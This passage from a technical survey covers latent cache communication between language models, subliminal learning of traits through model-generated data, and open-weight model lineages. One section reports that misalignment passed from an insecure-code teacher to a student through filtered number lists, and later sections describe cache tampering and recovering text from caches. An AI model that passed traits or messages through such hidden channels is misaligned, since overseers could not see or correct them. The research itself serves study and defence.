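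Chen and colleagues also tested a setup closer to the division of reading described at the start. Two agents each read some of the documents for a HotpotQA question without knowing the question. A third agent, the receiver, answered it from their translated caches and a few irrelevant documents of its own. With 8B readers and a 4B receiver, the receiver got 56.0% of answers exactly right, compared with 35.9% when it read every document itself. The translator had trained on about 20,000 HotpotQA examples and the receiver had not, so this result doesn't show that caches are better than text for this task.

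### Replacing the message

Another test, which Zhang and Xin used on the Pythia models, is to give the receiver a message that the sender produced for a different question. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, use this to split the effect of a message into two parts:

A_right − A_none = (A_other − A_none) + (A_right − A_other)

Here A is the receiver's accuracy with the right message, another question's message or no message. The first bracket is the benefit of having any message, and the second is the benefit of its content. They tested LatentMAS, in which copies of one model pass on their caches. On MATH-500, the right messages raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15 points, and messages from other problems raised it by 8.3. For Qwen3-8B, the gains were 10 and 8.1 points. The samples were small, with 60 and 40 problems.

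Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, ran the same type of test on sets of 500 questions. On medical questions, Qwen3-8B scored 75.2% with the question's own cache, 74.8% with another question's cache and 64.2% with no cache. Nearly all the benefit came from having a cache, regardless of which question it came from. Part of the benefit was in formatting. Without a cache, 554 of 2,500 answers were unreadable, compared with 34 when the model had the question's own cache.

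In these tests, the receiver could read the question. Cheng and colleagues also built a task in which it lacked the facts it needed to answer. The sender read four statements, each pairing a made-up name with a made-up code word. The receiver had to choose which of the four names went with a given code word, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for LatentMAS, the version of KVComm that passes about 30% of the layers, and Cache-to-Cache. The receiver was always Qwen3-8B. The sender was another copy of it, except in the last row, where it was Qwen2.5-7B.

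| System | Right cache | Another example's cache | Cache without the relevant facts | Cache of zeros | Facts as text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100.0 | 11.1 | 24.3 | 1.8 | 100.0 |
| KVComm | 31.6 | 22.6 | 23.8 | 24.3 | 99.8 |
| Cache-to-Cache | 23.0 | 22.7 | 21.3 | 6.0 | 99.8 |

With LatentMAS, another example's cache pushed accuracy below chance because about 64% of the receiver's answers were the ones that would have been right for the other example. With Cache-to-Cache, swapping in another example's cache made no detectable difference. Accuracy was much lower with the cache of zeros, so the fuser was clearly affecting the receiver, but apparently not by passing on the facts. A second version of the task, written in ordinary prose, gave the same result.

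The gains Fu and colleagues reported may still depend partly on the sender's content. Cheng and colleagues tested only one released fuser, for a model pair on which Fu and colleagues reported a single small gain, and Cache-to-Cache trains its fusers on questions that both models can read. But Chen and colleagues found the same weakness. When they hid the question from the receiver, Cache-to-Cache solved at most 3% of MATH-500 problems for any model pair.

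The wrong message can also be worse than none. Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, studied diffusion language models, which write an answer by revising a partly masked text several times. Each of two agents read one of the two facts needed to answer a science question, and they exchanged messages of four short vectors. The receiver's accuracy was 72.6% without messages, 80.8% with the right ones and 46.8% with messages from questions that had a different answer. The researchers had trained the encoder to preserve the answer label, so the vectors may have carried little more than the sender's preferred option. In a synthetic task, they changed a fact in the sender's text, and in 73% of cases the receiver switched to the answer that fitted the new fact.

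Both agents ran the same model, so this experiment tests whether a receiver uses a message, not whether unrelated models can exchange one. None of these audits covered the DeepMind translators or those of Chen and colleagues. For the Mistral pair, hiding the question already rules out most of what replacing the message would test for, but the DeepMind result would be much more convincing with that test.

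### The cost of connecting many models

If every pair of models has its own translators, one for each direction, N models need N(N − 1) translators. With a shared space, N models need 2N, because each model needs one translator into the space and one out of it.

| Number of models | Separate translators for each pair | Translators with a shared space | Extra translators for one more model |
|---|---|---|---|
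| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 or 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 or 2 |
| 10 | 90 | 20 | 20 or 2 |
| 50 | 2,450 | 100 | 100 or 2 |

Translators also take up storage. Ninety fusers the size of the 956 MB one would take up about 86 GB. Ninety of the 39 MB versions would take up 3.5 GB, but training them would take about 400 processor-hours. Chen and colleagues' translators each work in one direction, and one with Qwen3-4B as the receiver has about 300 million parameters.

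The DeepMind researchers found that the translators for a shared space don't have to train on every route between models. Having to do so would reduce the savings from a shared space, because the number of routes still grows with the square of N. With three models, training on one route per step gave an average loss of 3.53 over all nine routes, including round trips, compared with 3.46 for the models' own caches. The researchers then added a fourth model and trained its translators only on routes to and from two of the other three. It could still exchange caches with the third, with only slightly worse results. All four models had the same design and training data, so it is unclear whether one space would work as well for models from different developers.

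Translation also changes the size of each message and the computation it requires. Chen and colleagues estimate that sending Mistral's cache instead of text cut the two models' computation by about half, because Mistral didn't have to write anything. The estimate excludes the translator's computation. Across the Qwen3 pairs, each cache took up 27 to 30 MB, compared with 3 to 4 KB for a text message. Liu recommends text when people need to inspect the messages or agents from different organizations have to work together.

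## Traits passed through training data, and whether they need a common ancestor

One model can also influence another through ordinary text, when developers train the second model on the first one's output. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait of its teacher from data that seem unrelated to the trait. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) used a system prompt (a standing instruction) to make GPT-4.1 nano favour owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't a properly formatted list, kept 10,000 examples, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning. Numbers from a teacher without the prompt had no such effect.

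Harmful traits passed to students in the same way. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then had this teacher generate lists of numbers, removed any list containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a student on the rest. Almost 10% of the student's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, compared with less than 1% for students of harmless teachers.

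Any model can read numbers, so if human writing linked certain numbers to owls, any student trained on those numbers should be able to learn a preference for owls. If the link is instead an accident of one model's weights, only a student with similar weights should pick up the preference. If the effect depends on the base model, then related models must share some internal structure, even though no hidden state passes between them.

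Cloud and colleagues tested every pairing of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o, and also paired GPT-4.1 nano with Qwen2.5 7B. They used only animals for which both models in a pair could pass a preference to copies of themselves. Students reliably learned from teachers of their own type. Between different models, only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed preferences to each other, and an OpenAI developer has said that these two share an initialization, unlike the mini and nano versions. In a summary of the original preprint, *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues said the effect occurs only when teacher and student share a base model. The 2026 version also allows for base models trained to behave alike.

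### Why identical starting weights are enough

Suppose a teacher model has two weights, a and b, both zero. Its score for a certain number is a + b, and its score for owls is a. Training the teacher to favour owls raises a to 0.1, which also raises its number score to 0.1. A student that starts as a copy of the original model then trains only to match the teacher's number score. Both weights affect that score equally, so a step of gradient descent might raise each to 0.05. The student's owl score is now 0.05, although its training data contained nothing about owls. In a different student, whose owl score is a − b, the same step would leave the owl score at zero.

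Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let J be the matrix of derivatives that shows how each output changes with each weight at the common starting point. If the teacher's weights move by a small amount εΔ, its outputs change by about εJΔ. A student that imitates those outputs under squared error, with learning rate α, moves by αεJᵀJΔ. The student's movement and the teacher's direction satisfy

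(αεJᵀJΔ) · Δ = αε|JΔ|² ≥ 0

so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction or, at worst, at right angles to it. Unless the two are at right angles, a small enough step also improves the student on whatever loss the teacher trained on, whichever inputs the student sees.

The theorem assumes that both models start from identical weights, that each takes one small step, and that the student learns from the teacher's full outputs. The language model experiments instead used many steps on sampled, filtered text. If the starting weights differ, the student's step is approximately the one it would have taken by imitating the teacher before the teacher had the trait. This suggests that transfer would be weaker, but the theorem can't rule it out because it gives only a sufficient condition.

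Cloud and colleagues also tested the effect on small classifiers of handwritten digits. They gave the classifiers extra outputs with no assigned meaning, and trained the teacher on digits without using those outputs. They then trained a student with the same initial random weights to copy only the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, and it could recognize digits. A student with different initial weights couldn't, but it partly succeeded if it first learned to imitate the untrained teacher's extra outputs, even when its architecture differed. In a version with only three extra outputs, accuracy levelled off at about 37%, compared with 10% for guessing.

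### Varying one shared property at a time

Two commercial models usually differ in starting weights, data, size and design at once. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, separated these properties using small base models from the Pythia and OLMo families, whose developers released versions with controlled differences. Some Pythia models released as having different starting weights turned out to have the same ones, so the researchers trained two replacements.

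The researchers fine-tuned each teacher to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a chosen animal, then trained students on 10,000 of its number lists. They trained control students on number lists from an unmodified base model. They repeated this with many training settings and counted the students whose probability of naming the animal exceeded every control's. The table shows this count, its 95th percentile under random reshuffling, and how far those students exceeded their matched controls, in percentage points.

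| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Number of such students | Chance limit | Median gain | 95th percentile | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: the same trained model | 97% | 5,806 | 258 | 35.3 | 86.1 | 98.9 |
| Pythia: starting weights, not data order | 47% | 5,730 | 383 | 6.0 | 34.9 | 85.7 |
| Pythia: data order, not starting weights | 16% | 957 | 264 | 1.9 | 8.0 | 29.2 |
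| Pythia: neither | 19% | 5,010 | 586 | 0.8 | 9.4 | 61.1 |
| OLMo: the same trained model | 86% | 907 | 62 | 9.6 | 30.2 | 50.2 |
| OLMo: starting weights, not corpus | 37% | 785 | 101 | 2.1 | 5.5 | 13.5 |
| OLMo: corpus, not starting weights | 48% | 501 | 61 | 3.4 | 8.1 | 14.1 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 767 | 101 | 2.5 | 6.4 | 12.2 |
| Pythia 160M and 410M | 18% | 1,703 | 401 | 1.9 | 12.2 | 44.8 |
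| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 774 | 229 | 2.5 | 7.6 | 18.9 |

Transfer occurred in every condition, so none of these shared properties is necessary. But it was far stronger when teacher and student came from the same trained checkpoint. Sharing only the random starting weights helped a good deal in Pythia but not at all in OLMo, which is another reason to define ancestry by a trained checkpoint. The table's gains exclude students that didn't beat every control, so they overstate typical transfer between different models. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

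These results don't necessarily conflict with the failures that Cloud and colleagues reported. Cloud and colleagues compared the GPT models by counting the animals in sampled answers and averaging five runs per pairing. That test would not have detected a gain of one or two percentage points in a fifth of runs. Tang and colleagues measured the probabilities directly and had thousands of runs.

Tang and colleagues also tested soft labels, where the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from text the teacher wrote. The student wrote continuations of ordinary documents, and the teacher supplied its probabilities at each position. Every student showed the preference more than its control did, whether or not it shared starting weights, data order or corpus with its teacher, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. The preference also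 passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs from different families.

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that transfer is less surprising with soft labels than with sampled tokens. A teacher that favours bears can raise the probability of "bear" at positions where no bear appears in the text, and the student learns directly from that probability. Tang and colleagues tested this using only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position. Removing animal names from the loss sharply reduced transfer. Some transfer remained between copies of one model, but almost none remained in a similar test from Pythia 160M to 410M. Much of the soft-label transfer between different models may therefore come from the probabilities of trait-related words in their shared vocabulary, rather than from hidden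 links between unrelated tokens.

Transfer between two models can also fail because one is a poor teacher or the other a poor student, rather than because they are mismatched. When Tang and colleagues paired checkpoints from different stages of one Pythia training run, some taught well but learned poorly, and others did the reverse. With soft labels, a checkpoint from step 2,000 could pass a preference to much later checkpoints but learned almost nothing from them. In the number-list experiments, a teacher score multiplied by a student score, with a correction for how close the checkpoints were, explained 95% to 98% of the variation.

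Shared ancestry therefore strengthens transfer through sampled numbers without being necessary for it, and with soft labels it gave no consistent benefit.

### Rival explanations

Researchers disagree about how numbers can carry a preference. Three papers from 2026 give different accounts: *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues), *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues), and *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues).

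| Account | How the trait passes | What it implies for models with different bases |
|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues | The student learns to shift its hidden states in the direction that the prompt shifted the teacher's | Little transfer, because the same concept affects number predictions differently in each model |
| Nief and colleagues | Some LoRA settings fit the numbers with an update that also changes the preference | Nothing definite |
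| Brockers and colleagues | Copying outputs through a compatible output layer pulls the student's last hidden states towards the teacher's | Transfer is possible if the output layers are compatible |

Blank and colleagues measured the average change that a trait prompt makes to the teacher's hidden states. When they removed this direction while the teacher wrote its numbers, the students learned almost nothing of the trait. When they added the direction to a model without the prompt, the model's numbers passed on the trait. To test why transfer between models is weak, they also steered models with their own direction for a trait. This usually helped a model predict the numbers it had written under the trait prompt, but it made OLMo 3 7B worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen2.5 7B had written for the same trait.

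A single direction doesn't seem to explain every case. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) found that students of steered teachers imitated the steering vector but students of prompted teachers did not. This may differ from Blank and colleagues' result partly because Hadley and Gultepe computed their vector from requests to describe an animal, while Blank and colleagues used the trait prompt itself. But Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a steering vector on numbers from a prompted teacher.

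More complex traits give stronger evidence against the single-vector account. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, then trained a student from the same base on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variance in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's. A steering vector trained directly on the task did as well as the student on inputs within the training range, but it explained only 11% of the variance outside that range, compared with the student's 29%. In another experiment, students partly learned to answer in French only when a prompt contained a female name.

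Nief and colleagues varied the rank of the LoRA adapter in Qwen2.5 7B and found that transfer was strongest at middle ranks and vanished with full fine-tuning. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank, Given the Right Learning Rate and Enough Data*, replied that the earlier tests used one learning rate for all ranks and too little data. With a suitable learning rate for each rank and 250,000 examples, the trait transferred at every rank, and full fine-tuning came close with up to a million. Tang and colleagues also found transfer with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent, which counts against Blank and colleagues' claim that subliminal learning needs an optimizer like Adam. Evidently, LoRA and the choice of optimizer affect how easily the trait transfers but are not the cause of the transfer.

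Nief and colleagues also found that whether a student shows a trait can depend on the system prompt. After training at rank 32 on a wolf-favouring teacher's numbers, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the system prompt used in training. With an empty system prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9%, close to the original model's 8.9%. A student that doesn't show a trait in a particular test may therefore still have learned it.

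Brockers and colleagues returned to digit classifiers and replaced one part of the student at a time with new random weights. Replacing the hidden layers weakened the effect but didn't remove it if there were enough extra outputs. Even a student with a different architecture could learn. Replacing the output layer for the digits reduced accuracy to chance, and replacing the layer for the extra outputs nearly eliminated the effect.

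The reason is similar to the earlier argument about the last hidden state. If Ω is the shared matrix that produces the extra outputs, a student that copies them makes

Ωz_student ≈ Ωz_teacher

where z is the last hidden state. With enough independent outputs, the two hidden states must be nearly equal, however each network computed its own. The student's digit outputs then work if the matrix that reads them also matches the teacher's. It is hard to reconcile this with the partial success that Cloud and colleagues had after imitation, because they describe matching only the extra outputs, which should have left the digit layer incompatible.

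A language model uses the same output matrix to score numbers and animal names. For a preference to pass between independently trained models, a change in hidden states that makes the teacher's numbers more likely must also make the teacher's preferred animal more likely in the student. Hadley and Gultepe think that such links are mostly accidents of the weights. As evidence, they report that adding random noise to a model before making both teacher and student from it made transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B. They conclude that shared initialization is necessary, but Tang and colleagues' results suggest that some of the links recur in separate training runs.

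### Learning from outputs compared with reading hidden states

Subliminal learning doesn't require shared coordinates. A student identical to the teacher's base model except for the order of its hidden units would learn the teacher's preference as well as the base model would. It gives the same outputs as the base model, and each training step makes the same changes to its weights, only in the new order. But if it received the teacher's hidden states directly, it would apply its weights to the wrong units' values, like the two-unit network with its units swapped.

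Training also performs much of the conversion that a translator performs when models exchange hidden states. It adjusts the student's weights over thousands of examples until the student's outputs match the teacher's, so the student can represent what it learns in its own coordinates. A model that receives a raw latent message has to use the sender's vectors immediately, with its weights fixed.

Transferring a preference can also take much less information than sending a latent message. Tang and colleagues chose their animals from 46 candidates, so identifying one takes less than six bits, and the student had 10,000 number lists to learn it from. A latent message may have to convey many facts from a document the receiver has never seen. Transfer of a preference between independently trained models is therefore compatible with the DeepMind result, in which two models with different seeds had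 much higher perplexity when they used each other's caches unchanged.

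## Open-weight lineages shared by several developers

Two companies that fine-tune the same public base model produce related models, even if the companies have never been in contact. This happens often because many developers start from open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. The main site for sharing them is Hugging Face. At the end of November 2026, it held more than three million public models, including over 170,000 built on Alibaba's Qwen family, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news article on the site's latest survey.

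### How many models descend from Qwen and other open bases

Counts of Qwen's derivatives vary widely by method. Hugging Face's spring survey (2026) gave a narrow count and a much larger one that included every model tagged with Qwen's name. Constellation Research quotes an exact figure from Hugging Face's August survey, and Fortune (2026) gives Alibaba's own figure from the same month.

| Source | Month in 2026 | What it counts | Qwen derivatives |
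|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | March | Derivatives of the Qwen family | Over 113,000 |
| Hugging Face | March | All models that tag Qwen | Over 200,000 |
| Hugging Face, quoted by Constellation Research | August | Qwen-based models on the site | 151,448 |
| Alibaba, quoted by Fortune | August | Derivatives, not limited to one site | Over 300,000 |
| Hugging Face, reported by 凤凰网 | November | Models built on Qwen | Over 170,000 |

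The August survey counted 82,506 derivatives of Google's models. Qwen had 2.6 times as many derivatives as all of Meta's models and 4.7 times as many as Llama alone, which implies about 58,000 for Meta and 32,000 for Llama. Developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, so about a quarter of Qwen's total was less than eight months old.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives a stricter count. It tracks about 1,500 prominent language models and identifies derivatives by the tag in which an uploader names a model's parent. It excludes derivatives with five or fewer downloads and files that only repackage a model for use on personal computers. By this count, Qwen was the base of 69% of new derivatives in February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024. Llama had 11%, down from a peak of 44% in August 2024. Chinese developers together had 70%, so DeepSeek,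 Kimi, GLM and all the other Chinese families made up only about one percentage point. European developers, chiefly Mistral, fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4%.

Developers may rarely build on a model even when it is widely used. In January 2026, DeepSeek's models processed 31% of the open-model text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Yet few developers fine-tune them, probably because the largest have hundreds of billions of parameters. Kimi and GLM account for very few downloads, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*.

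The totals for Qwen also overstate how many models share an ancestor, because Qwen is a family of models, not a single checkpoint. Alibaba has released more than 460 open Qwen models. If developers used them all equally, two randomly chosen derivatives would have about a 1 in 460 chance of coming from the same model. The real chance is higher, because some of the 460 are versions of one another and a few are far more popular than the rest. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models accounted for about a fifth of all Qwen downloads.

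Parent tags cause the opposite error, because they don't name the family's original base model. The third-largest source of derivatives in the August survey was Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-tune copies of other developers' models. Many of these are copies of Qwen models, so a count by parent can miss some of Qwen's descendants.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived from another if it takes that model's weights and adds training, quantization or merging, but not if it only uses the same architecture or code. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) covers about 1.86 million models from a July 2025 snapshot, with 3.02 million recorded parent-child links. Because there are more links than models, some models must have more than one parent, as merged models do, for example.

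*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covers the same number of models, gives IBM's Granite 3.1 and its 146 derivatives as an example of a single family. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) used 2,556,240 records from February 2026. It combined several metadata fields to find each model's parents because no single field was complete.

None of these counts include models that companies keep on their own servers, so commercial use of other developers' bases could be much wider than they show. One confirmed case is Tinker, a fine-tuning service from the American company Thinking Machines. According to Hugging Face, every model Tinker offered as of March 2026 was built on open weights. Two Tinker customers who chose the same base would therefore own sibling models.

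### Testing ancestry that developers don't disclose

An earlier survey cited in *modelDNA* (2026) found that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face had no documented parent. Developers' claims can also be wrong. In September 2024, Reflection-70B's promoters marketed it as a breakthrough in fine-tuning, but other users compared weights and found that the claims were wrong.

The arbitrary order of hidden units makes an exact statistical test possible. If two models began from independent random weights, the first unit in one has no reason to resemble the first unit in the other, so the actual order should match no better than a random one. A tester measures how similar the two models' weights are, unit by unit. The tester then randomly reorders one model's units and measures again. If m out of T random orders match at least as well as the actual one, the p-value is

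p = (1 + m) / (1 + T)

The basic tests in *Independence Tests for Language Models* compare two models' units position by position, then repeat the comparison with one model's units in random order. If none of 999 random orders matches as well as the original, p is 0.001. Similar training data can't cause a false alarm, because the data don't determine which unit ends up in which position. But a developer who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its units before releasing it, and the tester then has to work out which units correspond before comparing them.

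Other tests compare hidden states. REEF, an earlier method that *Witness Overlap* (2026) cites, calculates the CKA between two models' hidden states on the same texts. Shuffling the units doesn't affect this score, but independently trained models can score highly, so a high score is weaker evidence of descent than a matching order of units.

*modelDNA* treats a false accusation of descent as a worse error than a missed descendant. If a test wrongly flagged one in a thousand unrelated models, comparing a single base model with every model on Hugging Face would produce about 3,000 false alarms. Small trials can't rule out such a rate. *Who Built This Model?* included only 27 unrelated pairs, and even a test with a 10% false-alarm rate would get through 27 independent pairs without an error about 6% of the time.

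To make comparison efficient, *modelDNA* reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a seven-billion-parameter model, or about 1% to 2% of its weights. It always samples the same positions, so any two fingerprints can be compared directly. It can also estimate how much each original model contributed to a merged model. Suppose two sampled weights are (1.0, 2.0) in model A, (3.0, 1.0) in model B and (1.5, 1.75) in the merged model. The only mixture that fits is 75% A and 25% B. With thousands of samples, the method finds the best-fitting proportions by least squares.

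Most of these methods have been tested on easier cases than the ones that matter. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) relied on parent models that developers had declared, and used only models with fewer than three billion parameters. Developers who conceal a model's origin may also alter the model to avoid detection. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that each model has one parent, which is false for merged models, and that no intermediate model is missing, which is false when some were never published.

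Similarity alone also doesn't show how two models are related. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) uses the similarity between siblings in place of that between a grandparent and grandchild, since two rounds of fine-tuning separate each pair. This ambiguity matters in a dispute over who copied whom, but it matters less for latent messages, which depend more on how much the models differ than on how they came to differ.

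### Distillation copies behaviour but not coordinates

A test for inherited weights can't detect distillation. In 2026, US officials accused Chinese developers of distilling American models. Even if the accusations are true, distillation alone would not have given the Chinese models the same internal coordinates as the American ones, because a teacher's outputs contain no information about how its hidden units are ordered or how its residual stream is rotated.

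The DeepSeek reasoning models in Tsatsos's probe experiments inherited their weights from Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama and much of their behaviour from DeepSeek's R1. Probes from the original base models still worked on them, so a latent message from one of them would probably work much better with another model built on the same base than with R1.

A competitor can distil a closed model by training on the answers it gives through its public interface, but can't make a descendant of it, which would have to be trained from the model's own weights, unless those weights leak. A closed American model and a Chinese model distilled from it therefore need a fitted map between their internal representations for latent communication, like any other independently trained pair.

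### A popular base as an unplanned standard

A base model that many developers fine-tune could become an unplanned standard for latent messages. The developers wouldn't have to agree on coordinates, because all their models would start with the same ones. But they would still have to agree on several other things, many of which appear in Liu's list of details that papers on latent communication should report.

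| What to agree on | What can go wrong without agreement |
|---|---|
| Exact checkpoint | One name can cover a base model, a chat version and later updates. A hash, a short code computed from the file, identifies one exactly. |
| Tokenizer | If one developer has added or replaced tokens, vectors for the same text may no longer line up. |
| Layers and stage | The receiver may insert states at the wrong depth, or expect states from reading the text when the sender took them while writing. |
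| Position encoding | Keys may have rotations for the wrong positions, especially if one developer changed the RoPE settings to handle longer texts. |
| Precision | States stored with fewer bits take up less space but contain small errors. |
| Limit on drift | Fine-tuning may change the states too much for the receiver to use them well. |

Drift is the hardest item to determine because neither the number of changed weights nor the amount of training predicts it well. Two products built on the same base can also differ more from each other than either does from the base. If each product's hidden states are within a distance e of the base's, the two products' states can be up to 2e apart.

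A published standard has a specification, numbered versions, and conformance tests that check whether a product follows the specification. An open-weight base model provides only part of this. Its weights are in one sense a precise specification, because anyone can run the model to get reference hidden states for any text. Its release names identify versions only loosely, though hashes of the weights can identify them exactly. But no specification covers the models derived from it, so a conformance test would have nothing to check them against.

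Developers could build such a test from Bagheri's transplant measure. They would give a product the public base's cache for a fixed set of texts and require a recovery of, say, 0.95 on each task. They would then give the base the product's cache, since compatibility can depend on direction. The product would have to pass again after every update.

Developers could also prevent cache drift entirely by using ICaRus, in which every specialized model attends to the frozen base model's cache. If several companies used ICaRus with the same public base, their products could share caches without a translator. But the companies would have to agree on the method before fine-tuning, so the standard would have to be planned.

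### Four pairs of models

How much two developers can exchange depends on where their models come from and how much access they have to each other's weights. The table gives four typical cases.

| Pair | What works unchanged | What needs a translator | Who could train it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two products on one open base | Caches and hidden states, with losses | Exchanges that have to preserve fine detail | Each developer separately |
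| Two releases from one developer | Anything from most tools to nothing | Most exchanges of caches | The developer, or anyone if both releases are open |
| Two different open bases | Text | All latent messages | Anyone with enough computing power |
| Two closed models behind text interfaces | Text | All latent messages | Only the two developers together |

Suppose one company fine-tunes the open-weight model Qwen3 8B for legal work and another fine-tunes it for accounting. Each product can load the other's cache, but, as in DroidSpeak's tests, it may do badly on questions that depend on details in the documents unless it recomputes the cache for some layers.

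A translator could also reduce the loss, and the companies could train one without showing each other their weights. Each could run its own product and the public base on the same texts, then fit one map from its product's coordinates to the base's and another in the opposite direction. The accounting product could then read messages that the legal product sent in the base's coordinates. Each company could use the same two maps to exchange messages with any other company that did this. The DeepMind researchers' shared space works in a similar way, although they had to train the space itself.

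Two releases from the same developer can be closely related or have different architectures. Lin and colleagues moved a weight update from Llama 3.0 to 3.1, and it worked without alignment, so probes and steering vectors might transfer too. By contrast, Qwen4-35B-A3B, which Alibaba released on 4 December 2026, has a new architecture, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). TrustList's product listing, *Qwen4-35B-A3B*, describes a combination of linear and sparse attention and a smaller cache for long texts.

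A layer with linear attention typically keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of a separate key and value for each token. Such a layer could not use a Qwen3 cache directly, even if the two models' hidden states matched. A translator would have to convert a list of keys and values into a summary, a task that Heo, Chen and their colleagues did not test.

Mistral and Qwen are different open-weight base models, so they need a translator to exchange anything other than text. Because both sets of weights are public, anyone can train a translator, as Chen and colleagues did, and publish it. A company that had fine-tuned Mistral could try the same translator, but the changes from fine-tuning would add to the translation error. If the receiving model had also been fine-tuned, its changes would add to the error too.

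When two closed models are available only through text interfaces, an outsider can't take hidden states out of either model or put them into the other. Even if both companies had secretly started from the same open base, their customers couldn't use the common coordinates. To train a translator between the models' hidden states, the companies would have to exchange hidden states for an agreed set of texts, or one would have to let the other run its model. Until they do, their agents can communicate only in text.

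Even a perfect latent link isn't always worth using. Liu gives the condition for saving time as

t_saved > t_setup + S/B + t_align + t_inject

where t_saved is the reading and writing time that the message avoids, S is the size of the message and B is the speed of the connection. The other terms are the times needed to set up the transfer, translate the message and insert it.

If two companies both run Qwen3 32B, one could send the other its key-value cache, which takes up 256 KiB per token (64 layers, eight groups of keys and values per layer, and 128 two-byte numbers in each key and value). For a text of 32,768 tokens, the cache is about 8.6 GB. Sending it over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about seven seconds, as long as Heo and colleagues' hardware needed to process a text of that length from scratch. If the receiver is allowed to see the text, sending the text is just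 as fast and much simpler. Over a connection of 400 gigabits per second, as within a modern data centre, the cache would arrive in less than a fifth of a second. A latent link between companies therefore makes most sense if their agents run in the same place, if the cache is heavily compressed, or if the link saves the sender from writing a long message.

### Depending on someone else's base

Developers who build on a shared base model depend on its supplier for the next version. In November 2026, Alibaba released its flagship Qwen4-Max without open weights, unlike earlier Qwen flagships (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Other companies can pay to use the model, but they can't build their own models from it. They can keep the Qwen weights they have already downloaded, but those will gradually fall behind newer models.

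Even if the supplier keeps releasing open models, each new base can break compatibility between existing products. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, Qwen3.5 in February 2026, Qwen3.8-27B in August and the first open Qwen4 model in December. If one company moves to a new release and its partner doesn't, their products may no longer be siblings, and they would have to retrain their translators. Hugging Face found that interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average, far less than technical standards usually last. Llama, once the most popular base, fell from 44% of new derivatives to 11% in eighteen months.

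### Private text and unreadable messages

A public base also makes its caches easy for outsiders to decode. In a standard transformer, the first layer's input for each token is just that token's embedding x, because no attention has taken place yet. The key for a token at position p is therefore

k = R(p) W x

where W is the layer's key matrix, R(p) is the RoPE rotation, and x here includes any normalization. Anyone who has the public weights can calculate this key for every token in the vocabulary, about 150,000 in Qwen's case, and see which one matches the key in the cache. Repeating this for each position recovers the whole text. A fine-tuned product's keys will differ slightly from the base model's, but the right token will probably still be the closest match.

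Leaving out the first layer makes recovering the text harder but doesn't make the cache safe, because the deeper layers still contain much information about the text. A company that wouldn't send a partner a confidential document shouldn't send the document's cache either. Translating the cache offers no protection if the translator is public.

The sender's own contribution is harder to recover. In a system such as LatentMAS, some cache entries come from hidden states that the model fed back into itself, so those entries have no matching token. Activation oracles can answer questions about hidden states, but their answers are often wrong. An auditor might therefore recover the documents an agent read but not what it told the next agent about them.

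This also creates a security problem, because a receiver can't tell by looking at a cache whether someone has altered it or whether it came from a different session. Liu recommends treating latent messages from outside an organization as untrusted data. Liu also describes work by Brito and Baquero in which checking only the visible text missed tampering with a cache, while cryptographic checks on the cache itself caught the alterations the researchers recorded. Such checks prove who sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that its contents are harmless.

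### What agent protocols exchange now

Agents from different developers currently communicate through text and other ordinary data. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools and data sources, uses JSON, a structured text format, for its messages. Agents, tools and infrastructure for this protocol rose from 3% of the new applications that Hugging Face could classify on its site in 2024 to about 20% in January to September 2026, according to 凤凰网. A developer could attach a cache to such a message as a file, but the receiver would also need a record of which model, layers and positions the cache came from.

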